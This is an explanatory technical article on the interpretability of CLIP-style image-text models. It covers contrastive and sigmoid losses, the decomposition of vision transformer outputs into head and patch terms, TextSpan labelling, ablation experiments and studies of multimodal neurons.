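# Interpretability of contrastive image-text models

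## How contrastive image-text models work and what can be interpreted in them

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Training moves the list for an image closer to the list for its caption and farther from the lists for other captions. OpenAI released the best-known example, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in January 2021 and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and Google's SigLIP are later model families that use the same approach. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers represent and how the networks compute them.

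In 2026, the image encoders often work inside larger systems. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) paired 70 image encoders with three small language models, and encoders from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families ranked highest. *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) uses a SigLIP encoder, with its weights frozen, in a system that navigates by language instructions. Some systems use other kinds of encoder. *Penguin-VL* (2026), for example, builds its image encoder from a text-only language model, while the comparable Qwen3-VL uses a SigLIP 2-style encoder.

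### Two encoders and one space

Write $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder. Dividing each output by its own length gives the embeddings of an image $I$ and a caption $T$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{f(I)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \frac{g(T)}{\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the similarity score of the image and the caption. Both vectors lie in the same space, called the shared embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in CLIP's ViT-L/14 checkpoint (one released set of trained weights).

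The training pairs come from the web. OpenAI used 400 million images with the text that accompanied them. SigLIP 2 draws on 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures, in 109 languages (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., *SigLIP 2*, 2025). People who write such text mention breeds, cities, art styles and celebrities as well as ordinary objects, so training encourages the encoders to represent much more than a fixed list of classes.

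Training proceeds in batches. For a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of $|\mathcal{B}|$ pairs, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the CLIP loss as

$$-\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

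Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image, $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th caption, and $j$ runs over the whole batch. Each fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The left fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The scale $t$ is an inverse temperature in physics terms, though the literature often calls $t$ itself the temperature. A large $t$ makes small differences between cosines count for more. OpenAI made $t$ a learned parameter and capped it at 100.

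This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every cosine in the batch leaves both fractions unchanged, so a matching pair needs a higher cosine than the mismatched pairs it is compared with, but not one near 1. The loss can be low even if good matches have cosines of 0.3, and even if there is a modality gap, a separation between image embeddings and text embeddings. The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given image, even when the batch contains two photographs of similar dogs. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect.

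SigLIP replaces the contest within the batch by a separate yes-or-no decision about every pair:

$$s_{ij} = b + t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad \text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i,\,j}\log\sigma(z_{ij}\,s_{ij})$$

The sum runs over every combination of an image $i$ and a caption $j$ in the batch, and $s_{ij}$ is their cosine scaled by $t$ and shifted by a bias $b$, both of which the model learns. The sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number $u$ into a probability. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 if they do not. Zhai and colleagues start training at $t=10$ and $b=-10$, so a pair with cosine 0 gets a match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true rate of one matching caption in a batch of 32,000. Without this bias, the many negative pairs would dominate the first training steps.

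The sigmoid loss clearly outperformed the softmax loss in batches of fewer than 16,000 pairs, and the difference shrank as batches grew. The added bias matters more for interpretation because it gives SigLIP scores a fixed zero point. A single pair's SigLIP score can therefore be read as a probability of matching, whereas a CLIP score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

### Classification without training examples

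The same comparison can be used for zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples of the classes. The user writes one caption for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the captions and the image, and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image.

Suppose that an image has a cosine of 0.28 with the caption for "cat" and 0.25 with the caption for "dog". Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives 28 and 25, and the softmax gives

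$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

for the cat and about 5% for the dog. At a scale of 10 the same cosines would give 57% and 43%. The percentages depend on the list of candidates too: add "fox" at 0.27, and the cat falls to about 71% while the fox takes 26%.

An explanation of the decision between cat and dog therefore has to account for the 0.03 difference between the cosines. Anything that adds equally to both scores, as a general resemblance to a photograph of an animal might, contributes to the 0.28 but does not affect the decision.

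On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Tschannen and colleagues list a zero-shot accuracy of 75.5% for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 85.0% for the best SigLIP 2 model.

### Inside the vision transformer

Most of the image encoders in later sections are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model first cuts the image into small square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the "/14" in ViT-L/14 stands for this patch size. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, called a token, and the model adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. An extra class token starts out the same for every image. Its state after the last layer becomes the image embedding.

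Each layer consists of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network. Both blocks add their output to the tokens and leave the old content in place. The running sum is the residual stream:

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

$Z^{l}$ holds the vectors of all tokens after layer $l$, and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before every block and again at the end.

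Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. Every attention block has several heads, and each head decides for itself how much to copy from where. What head $h$ in layer $l$ copies from token $i$ to the class token is

$$\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token's current vector, $W^{l,h}$ a learned matrix that selects and transforms what the head passes on, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ the attention weight. The weights over all tokens add up to 1, and they depend on the image.

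The MLP processes each token separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the token's numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the token. The sizes below come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and the totals are products of those sizes.

| Model | Layers | Token width | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer | Heads in all | Neurons in all |
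|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (B) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 144 | 36,864 |
| ViT-Large (L) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 384 | 98,304 |
| ViT-Huge (H) | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 5,120 | 512 | 163,840 |

After the last of its $L$ layers CLIP multiplies the class token by a matrix $P$, the final projection, which carries it from the token width into the shared space (from 1,024 to 768 numbers in ViT-L/14). Since every block only adds to the stream, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write the encoder's output as a sum with one term per block:

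$$f(I) = P\,[Z^{0}]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

The subscript "cls" denotes the class token. Each term in this sum is the direct effect of its block, the part of the block's output that reaches the embedding without passing through later layers. Blocks also have indirect effects, because later layers use the outputs of earlier ones to compute new outputs. The sum counts these indirect effects in the later layers' terms, so an early layer can have a tiny term even if every later layer depends on its output.

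This additive decomposition does not apply unchanged to every model. The original CLIP release contained three vision transformers and five ResNets, which are an older convolutional architecture. A ResNet applies a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, after every residual addition, so the contributions of early layers do not simply add up in the output. For this reason, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) analyzes only the last convolutional block and the attention pooling. SigLIP models are vision transformers, but they form the embedding with a pooling head, an additional attention step that mixes the final tokens, so methods that read the class token need adapting.

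### Three questions and an unusual advantage

Researchers ask what information an embedding contains (for example, whether the vector for a holiday photograph records the beach, the number of people, or the time of day), which parts of the model put it there, and which pixels and words produced a given similarity score. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. The vector may contain the beach even if the beach does not contribute to the score with "a photo of a dog", and knowing that the vector contains the beach does not show which attention head supplied that information.

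The numbers in a CLIP representation don't directly show what it encodes. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), a paper from Meta and the University of Oxford, describes CLIP's representations as dense and opaque, with the information about any one property spread across many coordinates. Ordinary image classifiers have the same problem, and a researcher who wants to name one of their internal vectors usually has to look at the images that produce it and guess what they have in common.

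The shared space offers another method of interpretation, which few other vision models have. The text encoder can place any sentence in this space, so any sentence can be compared with any vector there, including the embedding of a whole image or one component of it. The projection $P$ in the sum above has already mapped every term into the shared space, so Gandelsman and colleagues can compute the dot product between one attention head's contribution to an image embedding and the embedding of "a photo taken in Seoul", and repeat this for thousands of candidate descriptions.

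Comparing an intermediate vector with a text embedding is not necessarily meaningful. The training loss contains only the final embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, so it does not tie an intermediate vector to a sentence that describes it. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that in two CLIP models and MetaCLIP, the tokens of patches that show an object score consistently lower than those of background patches, the opposite of what one would expect. A SigLIP model showed the same inversion, so the cause does not seem to be the softmax, which ties all images and captions in a batch together and which SigLIP does not use. Labeling intermediate vectors with words therefore requires independent evidence that the labels are right.

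### Probes, ablation and the standard of faithfulness

Linear probes are the older way to find out what information a vector contains. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trains a simple classifier on the activations of one layer while keeping the network fixed. For an activation $h_k$ at layer $k$, the probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, with $W$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples (this $b$ is unrelated to SigLIP's). If the probe predicts the labels well on new images, the layer's activations contain information about the labels that a linear classifier can use. In a ResNet-50, the probe's error on ImageNet classes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer tested. Later layers cannot add information about the image, so the fall in error means that they make existing information easier for a linear classifier to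 use.

Zero-shot classification is a kind of linear probe whose weights come from a sentence instead of labelled examples. Both this and a trained probe can detect information in a vector, such as the number of people in an image, that no later computation uses. The trained probe can also memorise its labels if it has too many input dimensions for the amount of training data.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a component by removing it or overwriting its output and measuring what changes. Gandelsman and colleagues use mean-ablation: they replace a component's output with its average over a dataset of images, then measure how far zero-shot accuracy falls. This removes the information specific to each image but keeps the component's typical contribution. They replace only the direct effects, the terms in the sum, so later layers still receive the original output. Accuracy can therefore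 stay the same even if those layers need the component. A small drop may also mean that other components hold the same information.

Polysemanticity also makes parts hard to name. A neuron or feature is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as violins and traffic lights. A single label then covers only some of these, and a researcher who looks only at the images that activate the neuron or feature most strongly may miss the others.

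All these methods aim for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose a head gets the label "beach" because captions about beaches fit its output best, but it actually responds to a bright horizontal band. Photographs of beaches would keep confirming the label. The mistake would show up with an image such as a snowfield under a pale sky, because the head would respond to it even though it contains no beach.

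## Which attention heads and image patches write the image embedding

### One term for each patch, layer and head

Gandelsman and colleagues take the sum over blocks a step further and split every attention term into contributions from single heads and single patches. An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, and each head adds up what it copies from the tokens. The projection $P$ is linear, so projecting the total gives the same result as projecting every piece and then adding:

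$$P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

The index $i$ is 0 for the class token and runs from 1 to $N$ for the patches. The vector $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the embedding from position $i$. In ViT-L/14, 257 tokens, 24 layers and 16 heads give 98,688 of these vectors, all of them in the shared embedding space. Adding them up over positions gives the contribution of one head, and adding them up over layers and heads gives the contribution of one position:

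$$c_{\mathrm{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{i,l,h}$$

Similarity scores split in the same way. For the image with a cosine of 0.28 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", the share of a single term in the difference of 0.03 is

$$\frac{(\mathbf{y}_{\mathrm{cat}} - \mathbf{y}_{\mathrm{dog}})\cdot c_{i,l,h}}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}$$

The shares of all attention terms, plus those of the MLPs and the initial class token, add up to exactly 0.03.

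The index $i$ stands for a position in the image, but the term at that position can also reflect pixels elsewhere. By layer 22, earlier attention layers have copied a lot of information between the patch tokens, so a term from a patch of sky may carry information about the bird next to it.

Layer normalisation complicates the derivation. In OpenCLIP models it sits between the last layer and $P$, and it is not linear, because it divides the class token $x$ by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the token's own numbers. With $\mu$ for their mean, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for two learned vectors and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant, it computes

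$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} * x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and treat them as constants. This reduces the normalisation to a multiplication and the addition of a fixed vector. They fold the multiplication into $P$ and divide the fixed vector equally among all the terms $c_{i,l,h}$. The sum is then exact for that image, but it does not show how $\sigma$ would have changed if one head's output had been different. The normalisation at the input of each attention block is easier to handle, since it only replaces $z_i^{l-1}$ with its normalised version.

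### The late attention layers

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated them in three OpenCLIP models, using averages over the ImageNet validation set. Replacing the direct effects of all MLPs lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14, from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16. They then replaced the direct effects of the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. The class token's attention to itself also has little direct effect, so nearly all the direct effects that matter for accuracy in ViT-L/14 come from the image patches through the 64 heads in those four layers.

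The test covers only direct effects, so it doesn't show that the MLPs or the early layers are dispensable. Neurons in the MLPs have substantial indirect effects through the late heads. The direct effect of the MLPs also depends on the task. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2024) kept only the attention heads' terms of OpenCLIP's ViT-L and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy on ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%, and accuracy on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, fell from 74% to 59%. Setting terms to zero is harsher than mean-ablation because it also removes their constant part, which may explain some of the gap.

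The finding about late layers has influenced the design of other methods. *DeAR* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP to new tasks, adds learnable tokens for colour, shape, texture, object and location to the image encoder only from layer 9 on, because the late layers contribute most to the image embedding.

### How TextSpan labels a head

A head's contribution is a different vector for every image. TextSpan, the labelling algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, looks for a few texts that account for most of this variation. For a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ and the head's outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ on $K$ images, the explained variance is

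$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\right\rVert^2$$

where $c_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average output and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the span of the text embeddings. Finding the best set of, say, 60 texts among thousands would mean trying an astronomical number of combinations, so TextSpan picks one text at a time:

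1. Collect the head's outputs on many images.
2. Embed all candidate texts and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
3. Compute the dot product of every text with every output, and pick the text whose dot products have the highest variance across the images.
4. Remove the direction of this text from all outputs and from all other texts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has the desired length.

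Suppose a head has only four outputs, already centred: (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The candidate texts are "colour" at (1, 0), "shape" at (0, 1) and "mixed" at (0.6, 0.8). The outputs' dot products with "colour" are 3, −3, 3 and −3, with a variance of 9. Those with "shape" are 1, −1, −1 and 1, with a variance of 1. Those with "mixed" are 2.6, −2.6, 1 and −1, with a variance of (6.76 + 6.76 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.88. TextSpan picks "colour" because its dot products have the largest variance.

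Removing the colour direction sets every first coordinate to zero. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 1), "shape" stays at (0, 1), and "mixed" shrinks to (0, 0.8). The variances are now 1 for "shape" and 0.64 for "mixed", so "shape" is picked in the second round. "Mixed" had almost four times the variance of "shape" in the first round, mostly from its overlap with "colour".

In the example, the label "colour" marks a direction along which the outputs differ, and two of the four outputs have a negative dot product with it. Similarly, the output of a head labelled with a text about black-and-white photographs may vary just as much in the opposite direction on colourful images. In the second round, "shape" and "mixed" point in exactly the same direction, and "shape" is chosen only because step 3 compares raw dot products and its remaining vector is longer. When candidates overlap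 this much, the choice of label can be close to arbitrary.

Basile and colleagues (2024) point out that TextSpan is nearly identical to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm. They also compared its output with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance whether or not they correspond to texts. For some heads in the last four layers, the texts that best fit the first principal component were almost the same as TextSpan's. For other heads the lists differed substantially, so a single direction could not capture what those heads do.

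### What the labels recover

The candidate pool has 3,498 sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of images, then requested more of the kinds that appeared in the first results, such as colours and letters. To test the labels, they replaced each late head's output with its projection onto the head's chosen texts and mean-ablated everything else. With 60 texts per head, ViT-L/14 reached 72.77% on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

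This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the texts describe what the heads do. A head in ViT-L/14 uses internal vectors of 1,024/16 = 64 numbers, so its outputs vary in only about 64 directions, even though the shared space has 768 dimensions. Sixty independent texts can cover most of these directions whether or not they describe what the head does. The comparison between pools is better evidence, because the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences about ImageNet classes did better still with short lists and about as well with 60 texts.

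Many lists have an obvious common theme. The table gives examples from OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, with the texts shortened. L21H11 is head 11 in layer 21, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Some of its first five texts |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | Geographic location | Arizona desert; Rio de Janeiro; Seoul |
| L22H1 | Shapes | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; sphere |
| L22H6 | Animals | soaring birds; dogs; dragonfly |
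| L22H11 | Colours | charcoal gray; sepia; red |
| L23H10 | Counting | six subjects; four people; the number fifteen |
| L20H3 | None apparent | wood carving; Spain; preschool teacher |
| L22H9 | None apparent | food; soap bubbles; hands in an embrace |

The first five texts for L22H8 are all about single letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that later work also found letter-reading heads in late layers.

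Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by retrieving the images whose head outputs were most similar to a text, and these images mostly matched the text. They also used single heads to compare images with each other. For one image, the colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while the counting head returned pictures with two objects. Such retrieval would not reveal that a head labelled "beach" responds to a bright horizontal band.

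Even a coherent list of texts may not show what a head detects. The texts for L23H10 cover both the number of people and written numbers, which are very different things to detect. Basile and colleagues (2024) describe this head as specialised in numbers and found it highly active on MNIST and SVHN, two datasets of digits. They describe L22H11, the colour head, as specialised in shades of gray. Its outputs on ImageNet photographs differ strongly from those on grayscale sketches of the same classes, which fits both descriptions.

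Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head may lack a theme because it has no coherent property, because the pool lacks the right sentences, or because it has a role only in combination with other heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* gives a more general reason: CLIP's ResNets have few heads compared with the number of concepts they learn, so each head has to encode several.

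### Removing the location heads

If a head represents location, removing it should reduce the influence of location on the model's predictions. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background and misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The usual measure is therefore the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

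The researchers read the TextSpan lists and assigned roles to the heads by hand. They then mean-ablated the direct effects of all heads they marked as representing location. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| OpenCLIP model | Worst group, intact | Location heads ablated | Best random ablation | Margin over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
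| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 5.2 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% | 15.2 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% | 6.3 points |

The random baseline is hard to beat because it takes the best of five, but the chosen heads beat it in all three models. In ViT-L/14, random heads alone brought 10 of the 25.2 points of improvement, so only the remainder is evidence for the labels. In ViT-H/14, accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, stayed below the 50% expected by chance.

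The results for the separate groups are consistent with these heads encoding the background. In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, while accuracy for birds on matching backgrounds changed by at most one point. In ViT-H/14, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. A water background helps the model classify these images, so removing this cue should lower accuracy.

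### Heatmaps from patch contributions

The position terms $c_{\mathrm{token}}^{i}$ show where in the image a score comes from. The dot product of each term with a text embedding gives one number per patch, and these numbers form a heatmap. *The Explainability Illusion* found inverted scores when comparing the final states of the patch tokens with the text. The direct-effect terms differ from those states because they contain only what the heads copied into the class token.

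Gandelsman and colleagues tested the heatmaps on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 images in which people outlined the object. They computed a map for the caption with the correct class name, subtracted the average map over all class names, and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object. The method classified 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.27% for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights activations by gradients, and 69.21% for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's gradient-based method for transformers. Its mean intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and marked areas divided by their combined area, was 54.50%, compared with 44.50% for Grad-CAM and 47.47% for Chefer and colleagues' method.

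High agreement with human outlines makes the maps useful for segmentation, but it is an indirect test of faithfulness. If the score for "waterbird" came mostly from the water, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and do badly on this benchmark.

Keeping the heads separate gives a heatmap for each pair of head and text. In a picture of Paris, L22H13, a location head, most strongly matches a text about a photo taken in Paris, and the patches that contribute most to this match show the Eiffel Tower. Such examples support the head labels, though only selected examples were published.

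In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be cautious about moderate values in any map of this type. They scored token embeddings against concept vectors in several transformers, including CLIP's ViT-L/14. On OpenSurfaces images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without that concept. The few highest-scoring tokens gave the reliable evidence, and detection got worse when the researchers included more than the top 5–10% of the tokens on the concept. They scored whole token embeddings, not direct-effect terms, so the percentages may not apply to the heatmaps of Gandelsman and colleagues.

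### Do the labels hold up across models?

Assigning roles to heads by hand is slow and makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) applies TextSpan to six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP, then uses ChatGPT, prompted with five hand-labelled examples, to name the property that each head's five texts share. Its entanglement score measures how often different heads share a label, so lower values mean more distinct roles. Its association score is the fraction of heads for which human judges found that at least three of the five texts fit the label.

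Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the human judges with three language models and counted a text as fitting only if all three agreed. This gives each head a Concept Consistency Score from 0 to 5. On 100 descriptions from three models, the verdicts agreed well with those of one of the researchers. The second-to-last column below is the sum of the published shares of heads with scores of 3, 4 and 5, so it can be compared with the association score.

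| Model and training data | Entanglement (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2025) | All 5 fit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.520 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 0.541 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
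| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

Both papers conclude that larger models are more interpretable, and the last column and the entanglement score support this. But the two middle columns measure almost the same thing in the same models, and their results differ widely. For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, 16.6% of heads pass in one paper and 77.1% in the other. Among the OpenAI models, the largest has the highest share in 2024 and the lowest in 2025. The fraction of "interpretable" heads depends heavily on who writes the labels and who checks them, and both changed between the papers, so it is hard to say which change is responsible. Even on the most favourable count, only a third of the late heads in the best model have five texts that all fit one label.

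Madasu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether consistent heads matter more to the model by setting their attention weights to zero. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the heads with a score of 5 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, from 68.22% to 51.70%. Removing the heads with scores of 0 or 1 reduced it only to 65.38%. Based on the published shares, the first group has ten heads and the second has four, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random heads, which reduced accuracy much less than removing the consistent heads did. The pattern is weaker in larger models and has exceptions. For example, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10 without its inconsistent heads than without its consistent ones.

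In their most direct test of a role, removing the location heads of a ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09% at naming the country where a photograph was taken, while removing heads for unrelated concepts such as animals had little effect. Together with the Waterbirds result, this makes location the best-supported role. The consistent heads also seem to carry social stereotypes. Removing them made the images that the models matched to occupations less skewed by race and gender in 11 of 12 comparisons on FairFace, a dataset of portraits, though most of the changes were small.

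### What the removal of heads can prove

In the Waterbirds test, random ablation helped ViT-L/14 by 10 points. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* that such gains are common. They suppressed a head by multiplying its attention to the patches by 0.1 and giving the rest to the class token. They tried this on each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B in Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on Chinese captions, and found that suppressing some single heads improved image retrieval. Suppressing the most harmful head raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, and suppressing all the individually harmful heads together raised it to 82.5%.

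An automatic search for the best set of heads, using about a thousand image-caption pairs, typically switched off 30–40% of the heads. With a search set adapted to ImageNet, this raised the zero-shot accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L from 72.62% to 74.11%. The same kind of search hurt retrieval on images of code, calculations and text, lowering the average share of correct first results from 17.1% to 14.6%. Heads that are useless or harmful for ordinary photographs may therefore be needed for other images.

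A rise in accuracy after removing a head is therefore weak evidence about what the head represents. Interpreting it requires a comparison with other heads, and preferably a prediction about which images the model should classify better and which worse. The interventions also differ in scope. Lin et al. and Madasu et al. change a head's output inside the running model, so their results include indirect effects through later layers, whereas the Waterbirds ablation changes only the direct effects.

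There is also good evidence that heads specialise from work that does not use text labels. Basile and colleagues (2024) ranked all heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L by how strongly their outputs correlated with the final embedding. They kept the top 5% (19 of 384) and deleted every other term, including the MLPs. Average accuracy on ten datasets was 71%, compared with 70% for the full model and 33% for 19 random heads. When they instead picked the heads using labelled images, accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST rose from 54% to 85%. A small part of the model can evidently hold most of what a task needs, and the other terms can obscure it. These experiments did not test whether people can name what those 19 heads represent.

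*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) later connected the naming of heads more closely to interventions. It studies models that generate text, using the output vector of each vocabulary word in place of caption embeddings. The method restricts the dictionary to words for a chosen property, such as country names, and ranks heads by how much of their variance these words explain, so no one has to read lists and guess a theme. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of the outputs of the top eight heads for country names, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect over ten repetitions. Reversing heads chosen only by their average score for country words damaged performance on both kinds of questions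 equally. This last comparison is useful for CLIP as well, because it separates heads that matter for a specific property from heads that matter more generally.

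## What single neurons respond to and how they affect the embedding

ViT-L/14 has 256 times as many neurons as attention heads, too many to label by hand. Most neurons are also further from the output than the late heads, so their effect on the embedding is harder to measure. The first large study of CLIP's neurons focused on which images activate them.

### Two tools for finding out what activates a neuron

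Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined four CLIP models in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, working mostly on RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up about fourfold. They studied the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons in this model. Each neuron applies the same learned filter at every position in the image, and attention pooling then combines the outputs from all positions into one embedding.

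The researchers use two tools to find what a neuron responds to. With the simpler one, dataset examples, they run a large collection of images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. The other, feature visualisation, creates an image. It computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times.

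Feature visualisation works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the result either mixes them into nonsense or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore steer it towards a theme, such as faces or text. They train a linear probe with weights $w$ on an early layer to tell images of the theme from other images, and then look for the image $x$ that maximises

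$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g$ computes the early layer's activations, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from them, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The second term is larger when the early activations fit the theme and raise the neuron's activation.

Both tools show only what activates a neuron most strongly. To see what activates it less strongly, the researchers divided a neuron's range of activations into equal intervals, sampled images from each, and labelled them without knowing the activation. They did this with about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations from zero, over 90% of the images were related to him. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

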